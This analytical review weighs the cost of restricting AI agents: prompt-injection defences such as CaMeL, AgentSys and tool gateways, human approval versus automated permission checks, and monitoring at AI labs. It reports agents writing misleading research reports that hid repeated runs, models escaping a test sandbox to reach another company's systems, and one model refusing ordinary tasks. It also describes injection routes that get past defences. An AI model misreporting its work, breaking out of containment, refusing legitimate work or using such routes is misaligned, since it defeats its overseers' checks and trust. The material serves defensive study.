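*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks in DeepMind's own tests. Not all of the failures can be attributed to the barrier, because models also fail some tasks without one. The paper adds that the second model roughly doubles the number of calls to a language model, and that going through ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Using a cheaper model as the reader reduces the expense, though not necessarily the wait.

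Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, compared eleven defences on GPT-4o-mini. Without any defence, the model completed 63.5 per cent of ordinary tasks and 30.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. Under CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the model completed only 30.0 per cent of ordinary tasks. IsolateGPT also stopped every attack, but the model completed just 6.3 per cent of the tasks. A separate rerun of CaMeL in *SecureClaw* (2026) gave nearly the same result as in *AGENTSYS*, with 29 of the 97 tasks completed and no successful attacks.

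Whether CaMeL's loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a hostile instruction, and a failed task does no harm beyond the missing result. With Wen and colleagues' figures, an owner would prefer CaMeL to the undefended agent only if a successful attack did at least as much harm as about 1,100 completed tasks did good. Few people would accept CaMeL's loss for an agent that summarises newsletters, but a bank might accept it for its own agent.

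Wen and colleagues' AgentSys design avoids most of this dilemma. Its main agent chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Before each tool call, it specifies the fields it expects back, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields. Before the worker can take an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, another model has to approve it without seeing the raw text.

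With this design, GPT-4o-mini completed 64.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than with no defence, and 0.78 per cent of attacks succeeded. Wen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the main agent's memory staying shorter because long tool results no longer fill it. The workers alone, without the approving model or a step that deletes suspicious text, reduced the attack success rate to 2.2 per cent, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell to 56.1 per cent.

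AgentSys gives no guarantee, however, because an attacker can put an instruction in a returned name. The main agent reads that name before it decides what to do next, whereas CaMeL's planner has already finished by then. An attacker who can try thousands of times may care more about the remaining 0.78 per cent than about the average.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) puts a gateway between the agent and its tools without changing how the agent plans. The gateway records the session and checks each proposed action against that record. For example, an agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, but the gateway won't let it do both in one session unless the declared task calls for both. The gateway also blocks actions unrelated to that task and requires approval for actions with a large impact.

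Muruaga tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 attack cases. Without the gateway, it completed about 84 per cent of user tasks. In strict mode, where the gateway refuses any action that needs approval, the score fell by 13.9 points to about 70 per cent. When a user could approve those actions, it fell by 8.6 points instead. The losses varied widely between simulations. In the bank simulation, strict mode lowered the score by 18.8 points and allowing approval recovered less than half of that, while in the travel agency simulation the loss was 4 points and approval recovered all of it.

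Muruaga simulated the user's approvals in this test, so the 8.6 points don't account for the time a real person would take or the mistakes they would make.

Muruaga tested security by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, as if the model had already complied. Without the gateway, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the simulation. The gateway stopped all of them. Of the 609 attacks overall, 18 still succeeded, and in 14 of those the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user, such as adding a calendar entry. The protection also depends heavily on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one combination on another benchmark, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9 per cent.

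In the fourth comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams where one agent gives orders to four specialists. The teams attempted 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which an agent might have to list the sensors on a cooling unit that could reveal an overheating compressor. Putting every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

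Protecting each agent separately also left a vulnerability. One agent would copy text from a web page into its orders to another, whose planner then mistook an attacker's sentence for an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send such text through a separate channel that the planner can't read. The change lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 per cent without CaMeL to 0.2 per cent with it, and to zero with the extra channel.

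None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this benchmark could measure the drawbacks of isolating that model but not any security benefit. This result doesn't mean the model is safe. In a public competition that Muruaga cites, attackers succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent.

### Why the figures differ so much

The table puts the losses side by side. A negative figure means that the agent completed fewer tasks with the restriction.

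| Comparison | Model | Restriction | Tasks | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | AgentDojo, no attack | −33.6 |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | AgentSys | AgentDojo, no attack | +0.8 |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL's policies, added to its fixed plan | AgentDojo bank, no attack | −29.2 |
| Muruaga | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gateway, strict | AgentDojo, under attack | −13.9 |
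| Muruaga | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gateway, with simulated approval | AgentDojo, under attack | −8.6 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Average of five | CaMeL's fixed plan, no policies | Industrial maintenance, no attack | −21.6 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | CaMeL's fixed plan, no policies | Industrial maintenance, no attack | −13.4 |

Part of the difference comes from which of CaMeL's two restrictions the researchers turned on: the fixed plan or the policies on where data may go. On the 16 banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 completed 66.7 per cent with the plan alone and 37.5 per cent with both. A second model fell from 70.8 to 37.5 per cent. With so few tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 points either way, but the drop is large in both models. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies, so the 13.4-point drop they measured may well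 understate how much the full system reduces performance.

Much of the loss from the policies appears avoidable. Garby and colleagues built a similar agent, RANDORI, whose planner can declare in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data may be used in a particular action. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner can allow the file's account number into the payment before the file is opened. The agent also tests its program on an artificial copy of the bank before running it on the real one. With its checks always on, it completed 75 per cent of the tasks using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. When Garby and colleagues removed the advance declarations, the scores of the two models they retested fell by 10 to 12 points.

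Attacks on this agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked it to read a file and pay as instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. This part of the loss does seem necessary. A system that tracks only where data comes from must either let files direct payments, including forged files, or refuse legitimate requests too. Telling a forged file from a real one would require other evidence, such as a signature on the file or a call to the supplier.

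The strength of the model matters because the planner has to write a complete program without seeing any results. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a model that programs poorly loses more from having only one attempt. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to add a description of each tool's output, since the planner can't look at a result to see its format. The results for the five models didn't follow their strength exactly. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest, also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the team version of AgentDojo, perhaps because it recognised a security test. Those refusals shouldn't be counted as capability lost to isolation.

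Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined had the same cause, regardless of the model. A tool's result showed that the job needed another step, but the program didn't include one. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued as if the data were correct.

How often this occurs depends on the tasks, and AgentDojo's are fairly predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A typical AgentDojo plan had about five tool calls and four branches, while a plan for the screen had about 41 calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to allow for cookie notices, missing buttons and programs that might already be open. Roughly half of each plan never ran. Under this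 restriction, leading models kept at most 57 per cent of their normal performance, though some small open models improved by up to 19 per cent.

Policies are also harder to write for agents that operate a screen. A command to send an email always does the same thing, but a click at a given position might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out. They showed that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious site through a branch that the planner itself had written.

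*AgentDyn* (2026) suggests the same for other kinds of defence. It has more tasks that require the agent to adapt as it goes. Most of the defences it compares kept GPT-4o above 50 per cent on AgentDojo under attack, but on the new tasks they all left GPT-4o well below its undefended score. Week-long jobs involve many more surprises than any of these benchmarks, so fixing a plan at the start would probably reduce performance there by far more than 13 points.

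The scores also measure different things. Muruaga's come from tasks under attack, where an undefended agent may already fail because it is carrying out the attacker's request. A defence that prevents some of these failures offsets part of the loss caused by its restrictions, so the same gateway might show a larger loss when there is no attack.

### When a barrier removes interruptions

All of these studies compare a restricted agent with one that acts freely, but in practice many owners don't trust an agent enough to allow that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files by default, but it asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox reduced these permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use.

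The sandbox enforces two limits through the operating system. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination against an approved list. Both limits also apply to any program the agent starts. Within these limits, the agent runs commands without asking the user. If it tries to exceed them, the user gets a notice and can allow or refuse the attempt.

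The agent needs limits on both network and file access. With free access to the network, it could send the user's passwords to an attacker, and with free access to files, it could alter the system to escape the box. With both limits, an injected instruction can ruin the working folder but should do little harm beyond it, so nobody needs to approve each command. Stripe likewise lets its boxed agents run with full permissions. The benefit lasts only while the box holds, and one at OpenAI failed in July 2026.

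The 84 per cent figure counts questions. It doesn't measure extra tasks finished, users' time saved, code quality or attacks stopped. It also comes from Anthropic's own staff, who may work on different projects from customers and probably know the tool better. The baseline is an agent that keeps asking, so the figure doesn't show how much less a sandboxed agent can do than one that never asks and can reach everything.

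The time saved depends partly on whether the user is there to answer the agent's questions. Suppose an hour of work includes 100 questions and the user answers each in six seconds. Removing 84 of them saves 8.4 minutes, or 14 per cent of the hour. But if the user starts a job in the evening and goes home, a single question can stop the agent until morning. Suppose the job would have raised ten questions and the sandbox removes each with a probability of 84 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that none is left is then only 17 per cent. Real questions probably come in clusters, which would make an uninterrupted night more likely, but how much more likely can't be calculated from the average alone.

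Users who get fewer approval requests might also review the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic introduced the sandbox partly because people who constantly click "approve" may stop reading what they approve. The 84 per cent figure doesn't measure whether users judged the other 16 per cent of requests any better.

The sandbox suits programming because most of the work stays in one folder until somebody reviews it. An assistant that handles email or payments must cross the boundary to do its job. Tallam and Miller note that a sandbox that permits email can't stop an injected instruction from making the assistant send confidential data in a plausible message. The owner still has to approve the messages or write policies about where the data may go.

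## Studies of people who approve a machine's actions

A tool, or a genie whose owner checks every step, relies on a person to judge its proposals. Amdahl's law shows how much this can slow the work. The benefit is harder to calculate because it depends on how often the person notices that the AI is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### Computer-assisted chess

In freestyle chess tournaments, teams could use any computers and advice they liked. At first, human help was clearly valuable. Two amateurs with three computers won the 2005 event, beating teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Only one machine without human help reached the quarter-finals, and a grandmaster with a weaker computer easily outplayed it (ChessBase, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*).

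The advantage soon shrank. According to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, a program running alone on 32 processors finished first in the qualifying round of the sixth tournament in the series. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by computers alone. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with a later, stronger program's choices. However, the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

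People helped chess programs more when they had longer to think. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed ways people still helped, such as noticing where two programs disagreed and making them search deeper, and telling a program when to stop searching. Some players on a chess forum thought this no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did in correspondence chess, where a player might spend a day on each move.

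A decade later, human input rarely decided correspondence games either. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards won a 1996 tournament with nine more wins than losses, but a recent world championship with only two more, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. So many draws suggest that people no longer add much to the engine's play, but not that they make it worse.

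In a comment quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern said the human partner became a net liability after barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. A weaker partner may still help. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) paired a strong engine with a program that imitates human players and found that the team could gain a lot by choosing the right partner for each move. But a neural network learned to make that choice better than an expert did, so the team didn't need a person to make it.

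### Experiments on joint decisions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the user of a tool does.

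The differences are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone. If the scores are normally distributed, the average combination did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone, but only 41 per cent of the results from the stronger partner.

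People and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The AI was also right 73 per cent of the time at identifying birds, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

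A short calculation shows how good that judgment must be. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person corrects a share c of its wrong answers, but also spoils a share f of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if

c/f > a/(1 − a).

To avoid adding errors overall, a person checking an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the person has to be at least 99 times as likely. A person whose skill never changes can therefore reduce errors at first but add them as the AI improves, which is roughly what happened in chess.

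The formula weights all errors equally. A company that supervises an agent may care far more about a deleted database than about a harmless command that the agent has to rephrase, so it could reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers the average score.

Newer research has found similar results for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't show that dividing the task caused the improvement. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the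 analysis.

Both reviews concern ordinary performance, such as accuracy or quality. An owner who approves an agent's commands mostly wants to prevent rare disasters, so a more relevant measure is how often people stop a dangerous command among many routine ones.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic measured this before it changed how Claude Code asks for permission. In the new default setting, called auto mode, another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous.

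Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. The agent may read files and edit those in its project without a check. For most other actions, such as running commands, the checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent from persuading the model to approve a bad command. The model flags anything suspicious in a quick first pass, then reasons about the flagged actions in a slower second pass. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and the second reduced that to 0.4 per cent. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and turns to the user.

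Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with an automatic check. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an artificial project. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic check.

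The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct all the results:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 per cent), only six more than the check alone. The testers weren't especially good at noticing what the check missed. They blocked about 5 per cent of those commands, compared with 15 per cent of the ones it caught.

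The testers also got worse as requests accumulated, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who click quickly.

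The human results are hard to apply elsewhere because the project was artificial. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Real users could do better or worse than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do several times better to match the check.

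The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The low false-alarm rate comes from the separate test on staff. The check missed more on harder cases, letting through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that it missed considerably more than 17 per cent when requests were deliberately ambiguous, partly because it doesn't examine file edits.

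Anthropic concedes that switching to the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command, but the August experiment suggests that few people do.

### Records of actual use

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the commands were fine. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole jobs, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

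A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the steps the agent would take in terms the user understands and can compare with what they wanted. A command may be a line of code whose effects depend on files the user hasn't looked at. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a danger. Anthropic also doesn't report how many bad plans users accept.

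Many users avoid some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of those who worked from the command line had written standing permissions for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. For these users, the automatic check replaces little or no supervision. When users can remove a burdensome restriction, measuring its safety benefit with the restriction in place overstates the benefit in practice.

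Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

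These percentages cover only flagged sessions and may not hold for all sessions. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones, about six of those would contain serious harm. If they flagged 300 of the automatic ones, perhaps because the agent does more in them, about seven would. Auto mode would then be slightly more harmful per session, despite its much lower percentage. The comparison is only reliable if the systems flag both kinds of session at similar rates, and Anthropic doesn't report those rates.

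The productivity figure has a similar weakness. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect their existing habits. People who already gave agents a lot of work had the most reason to stop answering approval requests, and would have submitted more changes anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. A trial that assigned the mode at random could separate its effect from the habits of the people who prefer it.

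All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and was about to change its default setting. It also commissioned outside tests, in which the firm Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. But even with every permission check switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly all attacks without the checks, the test provides little evidence about who or what should approve their commands.

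Willison (2026), the programmer who explained CaMeL, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but asks for more independent evidence and notes that the check allowed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. A software package could also contain instructions for the agent to download a harmless-looking helper program before running the package's tests, and the helper could then steal the user's data. Willison doesn't see how an automatic check could recognise such an attack, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can cause serious harm.

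### Prescriptions from a short list

In medicine, the law normally requires a person's approval. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a capability bound much like Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions, and can choose only from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or handle severe acne.

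For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

In the later stages, a patient can get a prescription within minutes without waiting for the physician, who can still correct a mistake the next day. This is reasonable for creams, because using the wrong one for a day seldom does lasting damage. It wouldn't work for a payment to a thief's account, because the money may be gone within the hour.

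The first stage is too small to reveal rare mistakes reliably. If the system made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one error would be only about 10 per cent among the first 100 patients and 45 per cent among 600. The early approvals can reveal a system that often prescribes badly, but assurance about rare harm has to come from the list, which excludes the most dangerous drugs.

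Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they saw each recommendation before forming their own opinion, some may have approved it as readily as Anthropic's testers approved commands. Agreement also doesn't show whether patients' skin improved, so the pilot, which is only two months old, will need to track their results.

The restrictions helped make the product legal. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can change how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period if the agency responsible for that industry consents. *Utah Statutes* (2024) requires each such agreement to limit the scope of the AI's use. An unrestricted AI doctor may well treat more conditions, but it couldn't get the same permission under these rules. The short list therefore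 excludes many possible patients but gives Nolla access to a market that a more capable rival can't enter.

That access is still uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can't waive federal law, which might treat the system as a medical device or reserve prescribing for human physicians. Tight limits also don't always satisfy the medical profession. Utah had earlier let another company, Doctronic, use AI for routine prescription renewals. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

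### Which approvals are worth the time

Suppose one in 1,000 of the commands from the payments company's agent is dangerous, and an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour takes six seconds to approve or reject each command. Reviewing 1,000 commands costs about $167. If the engineer blocks 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the company spends about $1,200 for each one it stops. If the company has no other safeguard, that is well worth paying to stop a command that would have erased the customer database.

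Having an engineer approve commands looks like much worse value once the automatic check is running, because the engineer then stops only the commands that the check would have missed. At the testers' rate, stopping each of these costs about $29,000, not counting the jobs that sit idle overnight. Few companies would pay this for ordinary programming, though a bank might for commands that can move customers' money.

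A project's real owner might add more than the testers did, because an owner knows what they meant by a request and the testers had no project of their own. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Asking people to approve actions is therefore more useful when they have to confirm their intentions than when they have to spot a technical danger.

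This favours approving plans. If reading a plan takes three minutes, reading 100 takes the payments company five hours. If its engineers reject 39 of them, as Claude Code's users do, each rejection has to save only about eight minutes of later work to make up for the reading time. The rejection rate may be lower on routine jobs, where there is less to disagree about, but the engineers could skip the plan for those.

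Approving individual commands can also make sense if the automatic check selects them. Out of 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous, a check with Anthropic's reported error rates would flag about four harmless commands and have a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous one. The engineer would see about five requests, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether people would judge such a short list more carefully.

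Some actions are serious enough to review carefully every time. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer needs longer than the six seconds allowed above to understand such a change, so this is practical only if these changes are infrequent. At the payments company, an engineer could approve the plan and the finished correction, leave the commands in between to the automatic check, and review a sample of small refunds the next day. A large refund would wait for a person to approve it, because the company might never get the money back.

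## What developers and buyers did

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, and Gwern expected agents to displace them. In software, where the records are best, Gwern's prediction was closer. AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This fits either prediction, because a tool can write code for an engineer to install. Data from inside OpenAI are more informative because they record how long agents ran.

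OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compares the running time of the company's agents with the working time of its research staff. Until June, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, agents ran for nearly 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days, for every day that a person worked. A single agent running around the clock would account for three of those days, so the figure measures how much researchers delegated rather than how much useful work they got back.

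Spending rose quickly too. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median had reached $2,400. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so other buyers have more reason to economise and are probably adopting AI more slowly.

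Outside the AI laboratories, Stripe and many users of Claude Code did roughly what Gwern predicted and took people out of the individual steps.

These buyers and OpenAI all kept people doing part of the job. Most of OpenAI's research agents are genies in Bostrom's sense, and a researcher decides what to do with each result. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's figures don't show whether people kept these decisions for safety or because the agents made them badly.

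### Success rates and the effort of checking

In October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

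Doubling the success rate can far more than double the benefit. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the researcher spends an average of

0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours

per task, so the agent saves only about 11 minutes. At 46 per cent, the average is 2.1 hours and the agent saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. Below 17 per cent, the researcher would do better to work alone.

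The saving depends just as much on how long the check takes. If checking took an hour and a half, even the October agents would waste the researcher's time. Buyers therefore have a commercial reason to start by using agents on work that somebody can check quickly, whatever they think about safety.

The rise from 23 to 46 per cent may not be entirely due to better agents. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may have learned which ones agents can do. They may also have handed over harder tasks as they gained confidence, in which case agents improved more than the figures suggest. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes for the success rates in its September report, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

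*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that is harder because the results take longer to check. Two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention, self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about this method, and both agents worked in a sandbox without internet access.

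On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the two methods at similar training times and excluded gains from changes the rules did not allow, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The sandbox explains little of this shortfall. Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper, and gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate experiment. None matched the original result, so part of the agents' difficulty was in carrying out an idea, not just finding one. But the comparison is demanding, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too.

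Both agents also wrote misleading reports. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better if the agent keeps only the best score. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run. Sol left the repeated runs out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. An oracle that reported its findings this way would have required the same checks, so the extra work isn't a drawback specific to agents.

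Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Such a system can use any search method, because people need only a proof from it, which the checking program will either accept or reject. A persuasive but misleading report does not affect the program's decision. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that takes far less work than checking the whole proof. A developer could therefore box the system and release only checked proofs while losing almost none of the mathematics it produces.

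Few jobs have such a checker. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own everyday work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. An employer with similar tasks needs a person to review the results just to get good work. Much of the reviewer's time shouldn't count as an alignment tax, because the employer would pay for it even if the agents were perfectly safe.

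### What the July 2026 incident cost OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Responding to the incident slowed OpenAI's research considerably.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the main steps the company took. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job which work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. That run was still on hold on August 26, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also postponed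 the release of Astra, its next major model.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI didn't say how much the delays cost. The incident wasn't their only cause, because the company had separately found early evidence that Astra might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks, which would have required stricter security anyway.

OpenAI published one measurement of how a restriction affected its research. On August 7 it required Astra to run only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline.

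These percentages imply that, out of every 100 processors, the number used by Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10, while the number used by other models rose from about 75 to 87. The restriction reduced the total used for this work by only two or three processors in 100, but it cut work on the strongest model by more than half. The real loss depends on how much more OpenAI learns from an hour on Astra than from an hour on an older model, which it doesn't report.

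The delays didn't push OpenAI out of the leading group. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI might have been well ahead without the delays, but a developer can evidently lose weeks of frontier research and still compete.

### Whether weak isolation was the costlier choice

OpenAI ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. Some safeguards would have prevented this, since a test can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to try. A stronger box or a monitor that only raises an alarm would not have interfered with the measurement. According to OpenAI, the models' activity outside the test environment didn't improve their scores, so keeping them inside would not have lowered them.

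OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, which in Leike's terms is a tax of about 20 per cent. Before July, the company monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

If the unmonitored tests used 5 per cent of OpenAI's research computing, monitoring them would have added 1 per cent to the total, equivalent to about half a week of research a year. A two-week pause that stopped just over a quarter of the company's research would lose more than that. On these assumptions, leaving the tests unmonitored was a poor way to save computing.

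Hindsight makes monitoring look better in this comparison, because OpenAI now knows which tests needed a monitor. Beforehand, it would have had to cover every gap. If monitoring everything had added 20 per cent to the computing its research needed, only five-sixths of its computing would have been left for the research itself, a loss of nearly nine weeks a year. The two-week pause would be a much smaller loss, so the case for monitoring would depend on the longer hold on the largest run, the postponed release and the harm to other companies.

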